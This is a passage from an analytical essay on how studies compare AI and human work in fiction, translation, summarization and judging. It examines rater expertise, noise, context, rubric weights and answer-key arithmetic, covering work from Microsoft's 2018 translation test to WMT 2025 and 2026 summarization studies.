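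ChatGPT 3.5 was weak by later standards, so the readers may help explain the result. Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, note that 90.4% of them seldom read poetry and that two-thirds didn't know the poets whose work they were judging. Much of Chaucer or T. S. Eliot is hard for such readers, which gives an advantage to an imitation that states its meaning plainly. The poetry study is good evidence of which poems these readers enjoy at first sight, but it provides little evidence of how the imitations would have fared with people who read poetry regularly.

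The test with *New Yorker* stories put the humans in the strongest position. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from each of 12 one-sentence plots, and each plot had a matching story from the magazine. Three experts judged each of the 48 stories. The experts included creative-writing professors, literary agents and trained authors.

The experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each story rather than giving an overall score. These "tests" adapted the long-established Torrance Test of Creative Thinking and covered its four dimensions of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The magazine's stories passed far more of the tests than the models' stories. When Marco and colleagues turned each expert's totals into preferences, experts favoured AI stories only 2% of the time.

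By the same measure, the experts who read Pron's synopses favoured GPT-4's 13% of the time, and the business students favoured the small model's 58% of the time. For the writing students, the figure was 23%, which is surprisingly low for a study whose result was "about equal", probably because it covers all 12 models. The best commercial models matched or beat the students in fluency and coherence, though people were still better at creativity and subtle humour. The result in that row therefore also depends on whether "AI" means the best models or all of them.

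### Two profiles of reader

Marco and colleagues then asked whether these readers valued measurably different things. They combined five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Four came from studies in the table, and the fifth contained ratings by crowd workers.

First, they measured 17 features of every story by computer. These included the length and grammatical depth of the sentences, the variety of the vocabulary, the ease of reading, the range of topics, how much the emotional tone varied and how predictable the wording was to a language model.

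Next, to allow for harsh and generous raters, they rescaled each reader's scores to run from 0 to 1. If S is the total a reader gave a story, its rescaled score is

$$\rho = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest totals that reader gave. For someone whose totals ran from 20 to 60, a story with 50 would get 0.75.

They then paired the stories each reader had scored and calculated how the two stories in each pair differed on the 17 features. They used these differences to train a separate random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, to predict which story each reader had preferred. Each random forest also estimated how much each feature contributed to its predictions, and those 17 estimates formed the reader's profile.

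An automatic method sorted the profiles into two groups without any information about who was an expert. One group was mostly lay readers, who gave most weight to the sentences and vocabulary and tended to like AI texts that had elaborate sentences but were still easy to read. The other group was mostly literary experts, who gave more weight to the range of themes, rhetorical variety, sentence rhythm and changes of emotional tone. Experts also tended to prefer stories that were less cheerful and moved less predictably from one sentence to the next. The writing students were split between the groups.

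This fits the explanations readers gave for the imitations, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. No collection had both lay and expert readers, so the two groups never judged the same stories. If Pron's synopses differ from GPT-4's mainly in emotional tone, then tone will predict the choices of anyone who prefers Pron's, whatever their reason. Some of the apparent difference between readers may therefore come from the texts they were given. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their models show associations, not causes, and that their distinction between experts and non-experts depends partly on the collection.

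### How noise can imitate parity

The general readers in the imitation study hardly agreed with one another, with kappa values from 0.08 to 0.26. Many of them may have been guessing. Guessing would pull any result towards 50%, which is also the result expected at parity.

Suppose a share q of judgments reflects a real preference, under which one source wins a share s of the comparisons, and the rest are coin flips. The observed win rate is

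$$w = qs + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

If careful readers preferred human stories to AI stories 85% of the time, but only a fifth of a study's judgments were careful and the rest were random, human stories would be chosen in 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 / 2, or 57%, of the comparisons. With 100 judgments, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 67%. The researchers would find no significant difference and might announce parity, despite the careful readers' strong preference for human stories.

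Subtracting one-half from both sides shows the limits of this effect:

$$w - \tfrac{1}{2} = q\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random answers shrink a measured preference in proportion to q, but they can't reverse it. If the general readers had preferred human writing, random answers could have lowered the share of times they chose the human excerpts almost to 50%, but not below it. Instead, they chose the prompted AI excerpts for quality about 57% of the time. The confidence interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a range of roughly 55% to 59%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

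On style, by contrast, noise could be hiding a difference between the AI and human excerpts. The general readers chose the AI 51% of the time, as one would expect if the excerpts were equally faithful to the author, if most readers couldn't judge style, or if opposite tastes cancelled out.

Correcting for noise widens the gap between the two groups. The estimate assumes that every pair has one excerpt that all attentive readers in a group would choose, and that each reader is attentive with probability q. Two readers then agree whenever both are attentive, and half the time otherwise, so they agree on a share (1 + q²) / 2 of the pairs. If chance agreement is one-half, kappa equals q². The general readers' kappa of 0.08 for quality gives a q of 0.28, and the trained readers' 0.41 gives 0.64. Correcting for noise with these values suggests that attentive general readers would have preferred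 the AI excerpt in about 76% of pairs and attentive trained readers in about 13%.

These figures are rough, because attentive readers can like different stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement among general readers for this reason, and their data don't show whether the disagreement came from differences in taste or from careless rating.

Raters can show a statistically significant preference without reading closely. If a few hundred people skimmed and always picked the easier excerpt, their choices would produce a consistent result. Lay raters often cited ease of reading, so this may explain part of their preference for AI.

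The companion paper shows that a smaller sample can also hide a difference. It took the majority vote of five lay raters on each pair, and the AI won 56% of the 150 majority votes on quality, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe as no clear preference. The main paper used 2,850 individual judgments of the same kind and found a clear preference for the AI, with a nearly identical win rate. After fine-tuning, the smaller analysis found no significant difference between experts and lay raters, while the larger one found that lay raters favoured the AI by a wider margin than experts did.

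### The text and the label

In all these comparisons, readers judged the excerpts blind. Outside a study, readers often know or assume something about who wrote a story, which affects how they rate it.

In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University measured the effect of a story's text separately from the effect of its label as human or AI writing. They had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told each participant that the story was by a person or by an AI. To separate the two effects, they used both labels for both kinds of story, so some labels were false.

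Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI's stories scored about 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Labelling a story as human-written raised ratings by a further 3%. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that readers thought were by a person.

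If a human story with an AI label scores 100 for quality and the two effects simply add up, the same story with a human label would score about 103. An AI story would score about 106 with an AI label and 109 with a human label. The AI's six-point lead would therefore shrink to three points with accurate labels and grow to nine if both labels were false.

In two further experiments, 905 people read human-written and AI-written stories and guessed which were which. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, no better than guessing. People who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

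The study is much more informative about readers than about writers. About 280 people read each story, so the ratings of the six stories should be fairly precise. But three stories are a tiny sample of human fiction, and a single dull one could have noticeably lowered the human average. The published results show that ChatGPT's three stories beat those three human ones, but showing that its stories beat human stories in general would require many more stories.

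The effect of labeling writing as AI-generated is better established. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which people rated writing lower when they believed a machine had written it. The bias persisted even when researchers tried to reduce it, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

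Readers may not act on the preferences they state about AI labels. Johnson (2025), in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, found that readers said they preferred human stories, but most spent as much time and money on a story labelled as AI-generated as on one labelled as human. A study that measures only ratings could therefore overstate how much a label would affect sales.

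### Newer tests

The trained readers who rejected prompted AI writing were judging work by 2024 models, and the *New Yorker* test used even older ones. More recent public tests have mostly used general readers, with similar results to earlier tests.

In August 2025, the fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog, four by AI and four by well-known authors. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the 964 voters couldn't reliably tell which were which, and they rated the AI stories higher. The voters were presumably keener on fantasy than the average person, so people who seldom read choosing the easiest text can't fully explain the result.

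The *New York Times* later ran a much larger blind quiz, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. With so many readers, sampling error is tiny. But by the noise formula, 54% could mean that most readers were attentive and almost evenly divided, or that only a minority were attentive and they strongly preferred the AI passages.

Neither test shows how trained writers would judge today's models without fine-tuning. The results for the fine-tuned GPT-4o suggest that the obstacle in 2024 was the models' default style rather than a basic lack of ability. If newer models have lost the habits that experts dislike, the experts' verdict may already be out of date, but it would take another blind comparison with trained readers to find out.

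### Whose judgement should count

Experts notice more, which is part of the case for using them as raters. A reader who doesn't know that Wallace wrote long sentences can't judge an imitation of him. The experts also agreed with each other more, which suggests that they were responding to something in the text and not only to personal taste. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues found some support for this. When literary scholars rated very short stories without knowing who had written them, the more experienced writers tended to get higher ratings, though the sample was small.

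Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues also argue that quick preference judgments favor immediate appeal over depth and lasting value. In the standard test, people read two short passages once and choose between them. They may not mind a cliché there, but it will grate on someone who meets it in every story. Experts have read enough to recognize such habits at once, so their judgment may be a better guide to how ordinary readers would feel after fifty AI stories, though none of these studies tested this.

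The case for using general readers as raters is that most fiction is written for them. If they enjoy a story more, it isn't clear why an expert's objection should count against it. Experts may also agree with one another because they had similar training. In the imitation study, the expert judges had also written the human entries. They came from the same kind of programmes and may have rewarded what those programmes teach. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because they preferred the fine-tuned AI's work to their colleagues'.

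Marco and colleagues doubt that any universal standard of good writing exists and recommend evaluating AI fiction separately for different kinds of reader. This is sensible as long as evaluators report which readers their results apply to. A literary magazine that receives AI submissions needs to know what its editors would think of them, which the general public's 57% doesn't measure. A publisher of airport thrillers would find the general readers' verdict more useful.

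Ordinary readers are clearly the right judges for one question in copyright law. When US courts decide whether copying is fair use, they consider, among other things, its effect on the market for the original work. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their results are relevant to this market effect because general readers resemble the book-buying public and preferred the AI's writing even when the model wasn't fine-tuned. But the study measured blind choices between two excerpts of up to 450 words, not purchases. Book buyers usually see an author's name on the cover, and the study didn't test whether readers would still prefer the AI's version if they were told who or what had written it.

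## What raters are shown and what they score

Readers who choose between two stories can decide for themselves what makes one better. Raters of translations and summaries have a source text to check against, but they can catch only the mistakes that are visible in the text they are shown. A mistake then affects the result only if it counts under the rubric. Microsoft's 2018 claim of parity in translation is the best-studied example, because other researchers re-tested the same translations with more text, different raters and different questions.

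### Microsoft's isolated sentences

Microsoft followed what was then standard practice. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with an English translation and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The 2,001 test sentences came from news articles, but the workers never saw a whole article, so a translator who kept a name consistent from one sentence to the next got no credit for it. The sentences and the method came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest for translation systems.

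Two groups published re-tests the same year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk changed how much text raters saw, while Toral and colleagues looked at the raters' expertise and the texts' original language. In 2020, Läubli and colleagues combined and extended these experiments and added one on the quality of the human translation.

### From sentences to whole articles

In the test of context, professional translators and editors compared Microsoft's machine translation with the vendor's translation it had tied with, without knowing which was which. They judged some pairs as single sentences and others as whole articles. One group could see the Chinese and judged accuracy, while the other saw only the English and judged fluency, meaning how natural it sounded.

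| Question | Raters saw | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

(Some of the fluency percentages are calculated from the published counts.)

Raters who judged the accuracy of single sentences had no significant preference, which matches Microsoft's result with crowd workers, but those who judged the accuracy of whole articles significantly preferred the human translation. Expertise can't explain the difference between sentences and articles, since professionals rated both.

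Raters preferred the human translation for fluency even when they saw only one sentence at a time. Microsoft asked raters to score only accuracy, so its evaluation left out fluency, the quality on which its system was weakest.

One article described a festival in Hong Kong, which the professional translator called the "Ullam Cultural Festival" throughout. The machine translation used "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence, especially without the Chinese, has little reason to doubt the name, but a rater who sees both can tell that at least one name is wrong. In another article, the machine translation referred to the family of the Olympic shooter Zhang Binbin, who is a woman, as "his family". The Chinese sentence doesn't indicate her sex, so a rater needs the rest of the article or some knowledge of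 the sport to notice the error.

Mistakes of this kind were fairly rare, however. One of the researchers, who is bilingual, classified the errors in 150 sentences from each translation without knowing which translation was which. Twelve of the machine's sentences had an error that only the wider context revealed, compared with six of the vendor's. Wrong words were far more common, appearing in 85 of the machine's sentences and 51 of the vendor's. Words were in the wrong order in 17 of the machine's sentences and one of the vendor's. A careful reader can often catch both of these kinds of error from the sentence alone. Seeing whole articles may therefore have helped raters mainly by telling them what the story was about, which makes ordinary mistakes easier to recognize.

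The vendor's translation wasn't flawless either, with at least one error in 81 of the 150 sentences, compared with 118 for the machine.

### A second human translation

Läubli and colleagues also ordered a new translation from another vendor, which had a native speaker edit the English. The editing made the text read well but removed some of its content. Part of the meaning was missing from 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 22 in the first human translation and 34 in the machine translation.

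The machine did better on accuracy against this second translation than against the first. Raters of whole articles preferred the human version 50% of the time and the machine's 41%, not a significant difference. On fluency, they preferred the human version by 61% to 18%. Whether the machine was behind people on accuracy or about level with them therefore depended on which vendor's translation it was compared with.

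Context made no clear difference here. The human translation led on accuracy by 12 percentage points when raters saw single sentences and by 9 when they saw whole articles. Showing raters more text favors the human translation only if it is better in ways the extra text reveals, and an editor who cuts content for style can remove that advantage.

### Professional raters and original texts

In the experiment on expertise, five raters ranked three translations of each Chinese sentence: the first vendor's, Microsoft's and one from Google Translate. They also saw the Chinese sentences before and after it. Two raters were professional translators, and three were language-technology researchers who were native Chinese speakers.

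TrueSkill, a statistical method designed to rate game players, turned the rankings into scores. The human translation scored 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20 in the professionals' rankings, a significant difference. The scores were 1.32 and 0.94 in the researchers' rankings, which was not a significant difference, although the researchers supplied more judgements than the professionals. The researchers also agreed with one another less (a kappa of 0.13, against 0.25 for the professionals), so the gap could be smaller partly because of noise rather than a real tolerance for machine translation.

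The texts also favoured the machine. Only half of the test sentences were originally Chinese. The rest were English sentences translated into Chinese for an earlier contest, so the systems were translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing. In this test set, the ratio of different words to total words was 13% higher in the original Chinese than in the translated.

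| Original language of the text | Human translation | Microsoft's system | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| English | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Both together | 1.59 | 1.23 | Yes |

The raters in the last row saw the same mixture of texts as Microsoft's crowd workers but still ranked the human translation significantly higher, so the source language cannot fully explain Microsoft's tie. The rest of the difference probably came from using professional raters, showing them neighbouring sentences, or letting them compare translations side by side.

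All these experiments were small. This one had five raters, and the comparison of sentences and articles had four for each question. Only one person classified the errors. The re-tests covered news translated from Chinese into English, so on their own they couldn't show that claims of parity were wrong for other languages.

### The same system in two contests

Better evidence came from the WMT contest itself in 2018, when an English-to-Czech system from Charles University in Prague scored significantly higher than the human reference translation. The organizers warned against treating this as proof of parity, because they thought their method needed updating for languages with so much training data.

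In 2019, all the texts were originally written in the source language, and raters could see the surrounding document. The same system entered again, and this time the human translation scored significantly higher. The human lead also grew with the amount of text raters considered. Läubli and colleagues put the gap in standardized scores at 11% to 22% for isolated segments, 24% for segments scored in context, and 39% for whole documents.

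The texts and the human translations were new in 2019, so the change of method may not explain the whole reversal. But the comparison within 2019 supports the same conclusion as the experiment on Microsoft's translations.

### Human translations at WMT since 2024

By 2024 the contest had adopted most of these recommendations. Raters now see whole paragraphs in context. They mark each error as minor or major and then give a score from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation. Most raters are professional translators or linguists, though for some languages they are experienced bilingual annotators. The organizers sort translations into clusters, and those in the top cluster are the ones that no other cluster has clearly beaten.

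Even under these stricter conditions, human translations have ranked in the top cluster less often. They did so for 7 of 11 language pairs in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) and for 6 of 15 a year later in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

The two sets of languages differ, but human translations from English into Czech and Russian were in the top cluster in 2024 and ranked about third and tenth, respectively, in 2025. The organizers had also chosen harder texts for much of the 2025 test, so easy material probably doesn't explain the machines' success.

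| 2025 language pair | Human translation | Best machine translation | Human translation's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |

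(A range means that statistical tests couldn't separate the human translation from its neighbours.)

The human translation ranked first in Japanese but behind ten machine systems in Chinese, even though the English texts came from the same pool and Microsoft supplied professional translators or linguists to rate both languages. One likely reason is that different agencies, paid by different sponsors, produced the human translations. A machine that beats these translations has beaten ordinary agency work, which, as the organizers point out, doesn't get the checking that a published book or a sworn legal translation would.

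The Maasai result shows why the scores matter as well as the ranks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human translation by 9.8 to 9.6 out of 100, but on the rubric a score that low means a translation is close to useless. Either the human translation was very poor or something went wrong with the rating, so the result doesn't show that a machine can translate into Maasai as well as a competent person.

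The organizers' reasoning in 2024 was also somewhat circular. They took the strong performance of human translations as a sign that their rating method worked well. This check is sensible while people are clearly better than machines, but researchers who trust a method because it ranks people first can't also use it as an impartial test of whether people are still better.

### Several translations on one screen

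Raters at WMT in 2025 saw one translation of a text at a time. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators rate ten of that year's English–Japanese translations again, with one, two, three or four on the screen at once. A rater who finds a mistake in one translation can more easily spot the same mistake in the others.

| Translations on screen | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human translation's rank |
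|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75.5 | 80.4 | 5 |
| Two | 81.2 | 85.4 | 4 (tied) |
| Three | 81.3 | 83.2 | 3 |
| Four | 81.1 | 82.5 | 3 |

The human translation scored 4.9 points below Gemini's when raters saw one translation at a time and 1.4 points below when they saw four side by side. This suggests that side-by-side rating helps raters notice strengths in the human version that they otherwise miss, although the differences may be partly due to chance, since the test covered only 97 passages.

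The same human translation had come first in the official contest, 3.4 points ahead of Gemini. The new test used different raters and left out the literary texts. The human translation fell to fifth even when raters saw one translation at a time, as in the contest. So the choice of raters and passages mattered more here than the number of translations raters saw at once.

WMT (2026) planned to use side-by-side rating throughout its 2026 contest. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) has already ranked the contest's entries with an automatic scoring program. Translations that people made by correcting machine output ranked first or second in every language pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 and never placed higher than eighth.

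If human raters agree with the program's scores, claims of "human-level" translation will need another qualification, because the best human translations will be partly machine-produced. But the program may favour text that resembles machine output, and FACET's developers say only human judgements can settle the question.

The reference texts are changing in the same way. WMT (2026) describes those for the 2026 contest as machine output that people corrected or a program selected. *In the Blind* (2026) describes one such set in which 99% of the references were unedited model output.

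The origin of a reference translation matters whenever raters or programs score other translations against it. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from the reference and to favour literal machine ones. A machine-generated reference could make that bias worse.

### Credit for good passages

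A rubric based on errors has a ceiling. A dull but correct translation and a brilliant one both have no errors, so they can get the same score. In 2025, literary texts got the highest scores of any type at WMT, and the organizers suggest that raters may have rewarded translations for being free of mistakes even when they missed the author's voice. (The literary texts were also the ones that the organizers hadn't selected for difficulty.)

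A smaller analysis of the English–Serbian results shows what such a rubric can miss. A translation researcher re-read nine translations of 40 documents and marked the errors, but also marked passages that departed from the English wording, kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural. If a translation has N words, of which E are in errors and R are in these especially good passages, its score is

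$$\frac{N - E + R}{N}$$

By this measure, the human translation ranked third of the nine, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT. It was sixth in the official ranking. About 4% of its words were in especially good passages, compared with about 3.5% for the two systems ahead of it and 1% or less for most of the others.

GemTrans, the system with the most credit for good passages at 5.7%, also made many grammatical mistakes and had finished eighth or ninth in the official results. Giving such credit therefore doesn't automatically favour people.

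Some of the human translation's rise came from the researcher's stricter reading of errors rather than from the extra credit. The official raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as wrong. This was one person's reading, and another translator might have rewarded different passages.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translation now surpasses the human reference on accuracy metrics, a reversal since Microsoft's test. It also reports that the ranking of systems changes with the method of evaluation. A single score has to give some qualities more weight than others, so systems of similar quality can change places when the rubric changes.

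### Summaries scored on four criteria

Summarization had a similar dispute. In 2023, Pu and colleagues declared the field almost dead, based on students' overall choices between pairs of summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argue that smooth prose can hide missing content when people make overall choices, and they had people score four qualities separately.

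Informativeness is whether a summary includes the main points, and faithfulness is whether its claims are accurate. Coherence covers organization, grammar and ease of reading, while conciseness means having no padding or repetition. Under the guidelines, raters were not to let their opinion of one quality affect their scores for another.

The study compared human summaries with those of five models available in spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The source texts came from five collections:

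- Chinese web novels
- scientific papers, summarized for the general public
- groups of news articles on the same event
- recorded conference talks
- European Union laws in 24 languages

For each of 1,820 source texts, three crowd workers saw the source and all six summaries in random order. They scored every summary from 1 to 5 on each quality and then ranked the six overall.

In the overall rankings, the human summaries had win rates of 0.66 to 0.90 against the five models. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence. If raters had been asked only which summary read best, the same texts could have led to a report that these two models had surpassed people.

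But the results don't fully support Liu and colleagues' explanation of the earlier findings. Their raters also made an overall judgement, and it strongly favoured the human summaries. In a follow-up with 120 source texts, human summaries had an average win rate of 0.71 on informativeness, 0.68 on faithfulness, 0.49 on conciseness and 0.42 on coherence.

So overall judgements don't always favour fluent writing. These raters may have judged differently because they had just scored each summary for content, which Pu and colleagues' students hadn't done. The human summaries may also have been better than the ones from 2023.

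Requiring the models to list the most important claims before writing narrowed the gap a little, lowering people's win rate from 0.71 to 0.66 on informativeness and from 0.68 to 0.65 on faithfulness.

### When true background counts as an error

Faithfulness can mean that a summary agrees with its source or that it agrees with the facts. Suppose a journalist summarizes a paper on a rare disease and adds that the disease affects about one newborn in 3,000. If the figure is right but the paper doesn't mention it, a rater who checks only the paper will count it as an error, while one who also consults a medical reference will count it as correct.

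Suppose a summary makes n claims, of which s have support in the source and b are true background from elsewhere. The two methods give

$$\text{source only} = \frac{s}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{source and outside evidence} = \frac{s+b}{n}$$

Suppose a journalist and a model each make 20 claims about a paper. The journalist takes 14 from the paper, adds 5 true pieces of background and gets 1 claim wrong. The model takes 15 from the paper, adds 1 true piece of background and gets 4 wrong. Raters who check the claims against only the paper can confirm 75% of the model's and 70% of the journalist's. If they can also use outside evidence, the journalist scores higher, at 95% to the model's 80%.

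Liu and colleagues found this kind of reversal in summaries of scientific papers, where the human versions were news articles for general readers. They used four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and check each one. With only the paper as evidence, the human summaries averaged 0.689 and all five models scored higher, from 0.724 to 0.752. When the methods could also search the web, the human summaries scored highest.

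On the other four collections, people led by about 0.06 even when only the source counted. The added background therefore affected the result mainly where the writer's job included explaining the subject.

The stricter method is still right for some purposes. A lawyer who asks for a contract summary doesn't want extra facts, even true ones. The models were also instructed not to add information for those other four collections, so it would have been unfair to reward human writers for adding it.

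The web-based results have two further weaknesses. GPT-5.4 did the checking in all four methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent checkers. Many of the human summaries were also already public, so a search for evidence could have found the summary itself or a copy, which would seem to confirm its own claims.

### The raters and writers in the summarization study

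The raters were screened crowd workers. Of 787 candidates, only 167 passed a test that required their scores to track an expert's on every quality. Liu and colleagues also dropped people whose later scores strayed too far from the other raters'. As a result, agreement was high, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.70 and 0.84.

This screening probably removed careless raters, but it also made the results reflect the views of five experts, one for each collection. A single expert in EU law, who was allowed to use translation tools, set the standard for all 24 languages. If that expert valued dense, complete summaries more than most readers do, the screening would have favoured raters who shared that preference.

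The length of the sources also makes summaries hard to rate. A rater can't tell that a summary has left out a major event without knowing that the event happened, and raters who are shown a whole novel may not read all of it. Some of the novels may run to more than 100,000 Chinese characters, according to the instructions that the models received. A rater who skimmed such a book could still judge coherence but would have to guess at informativeness.

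Some of the human writers also had an advantage. The "summary" of each conference talk was the abstract of the research paper behind it, so its writers knew the work far better than a model could from the talk's video and transcript. Professional staff write the official summaries of EU laws. Both the abstracts and the EU summaries are much stronger human comparisons than the website highlights in older studies, and this could explain part of the change since 2023.

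To test this, Liu and colleagues had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries, 24 for each collection. The workers followed the same instructions as the models, had up to two hours for each summary, and could consult reference works but not AI tools. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in every collection. For scientific papers, it rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points on informativeness and from 0.37 to 0.45 on faithfulness. The models still scored slightly higher on coherence.

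This is good evidence that the human lead didn't depend on privileged writers or on models having seen the published summaries in training. But it's surprising that crowd workers with two hours did better against the models than official summaries and published abstracts did, and for the novels it's hard to believe. Reading 100,000 characters in two hours means reading more than 800 a minute, well above normal speed, with no time left to write. Either the novels in this small sample were much shorter or the workers skimmed them. If they skimmed, the high informativeness scores their summaries received would suggest that the raters hadn't read the novels closely either.

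### Changing the weights

A study that scores several qualities often combines them into one weighted number. If people's summaries are better in content and a model's are better in form, for example, the weights can determine which get the higher overall score.

| Criterion | Human | AI | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 4.3 | 3.9 | +0.4 |
| Faithfulness | 4.4 | 4.1 | +0.3 |
| Coherence | 3.9 | 4.2 | −0.3 |
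| Conciseness | 4.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 |

If h and a are the human and AI scores on a criterion and w is its weight, with weights that add up to 1, the overall human lead is

$$D = \sum_k w_k\,(h_k - a_k)$$

If the four criteria are weighted equally, people lead by 0.075 points. With the same summaries and ratings, the AI leads by 0.065 points if coherence counts for 50% of the total, conciseness for 20%, and informativeness and faithfulness for 15% each.

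It's also possible to calculate how far the weights must shift before the winner changes. Let c be the share of the total that goes to the two content criteria, split equally between them, with the rest split equally between the two criteria of form. People lead by an average of 0.35 on content and trail by an average of 0.20 on form, so

$$D = 0.35c - 0.20(1-c)$$

This is zero when c is about 0.36, so people win only if content counts for more than about 36% of the total.

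The same calculation shows that Liu and colleagues' result is much less sensitive to the weights. In the sample of scientific papers used to compare old and new human summaries, the old ones scored higher than the average model by 0.34 on informativeness and 0.37 on faithfulness, but lower by 0.11 on coherence and 0.09 on conciseness. The models would come out ahead only if content (informativeness and faithfulness) counted for less than 22% of the total. That threshold is lower in the other four collections, and for groups of news articles, no split of the weight between content and the other two criteria would put the models ahead.

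People might give accuracy and coverage so little weight in a summary that only has to help a reader decide whether to open the article, but few would in a summary of a law or a scientific paper.

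## Agreement with human judges as the test

Researchers test whether AI systems agree with human judges before letting them judge, label or grade in place of people. The usual argument is that a model works at human level if it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Liu and colleagues used a similar test for crowd workers, who could rate summaries only if their scores tracked an expert's.

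When the test is agreement with human judges, people compete with the AI and also decide which answers count as correct. The result therefore depends on how consistent those people are, and it means little if the answers they agree on are wrong.

### Early claims

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 58 people, mostly graduate students, as judges of chatbots. Six chatbots answered 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and the judges picked the better of two answers or declared a tie. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

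With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63% for one turn of the conversations and 66% and 67% for the other. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when two chatbots were evenly matched and nearly 100% when one was far better, so a study with many lopsided pairs can report high agreement for almost any sensible judge.

GPT-4 also had faults that didn't show in the overall figure. On ten maths questions, each shown twice with the order of the answers swapped, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 trials when it first solved the problem itself and used its solution as a reference.

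In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT classify tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by stance on a law. On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with trained political science students, using only texts that two of the students had labelled the same way. The study could therefore show that ChatGPT agreed with the students more often than the crowd workers did, but not that it was better than the students.

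When ChatGPT labeled the same item twice, it gave the same label 91% to 97% of the time, depending on its settings, while two students agreed with each other 79% of the time and two crowd workers 56%. This comparison is weak evidence of quality, because a model can make the same mistake both times.

### The arithmetic of yes-or-no labels

Suppose every question has a correct yes-or-no answer, each annotator is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. If an annotator is right with probability p and a model with probability q, they agree with probability

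$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

A perfect judge (q = 1) agrees with a single annotator only 80% of the time, because the annotator is wrong in the other 20% of cases.

Researchers often use a majority vote as the answer key instead. An annotator who casts one of three votes disagrees with the majority only if both of the others disagree with her. That happens 16% of the time, so she scores 84%. The majority is right 89.6% of the time. A model that is also right 80% of the time, but has no vote, agrees with the majority in about 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104).

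| Who is compared | With one annotator | With the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator | 68% | 84% (her own vote counts) |
| An equally accurate model | 68% | 74% |
| A perfect judge | 80% | 90% |

Comparisons within the first column are fair. In the second column, the model scores ten points lower than an annotator who is no more accurate, because she helped write the answer key.

Comparing across the columns causes the opposite error. If researchers score the model against the majority but people against each other, the model gets 74% and the people get 68%. A model that is right only 73% of the time would also score 68%, so it would appear to match people who are right 80% of the time.

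### Mismatched comparisons in recent studies

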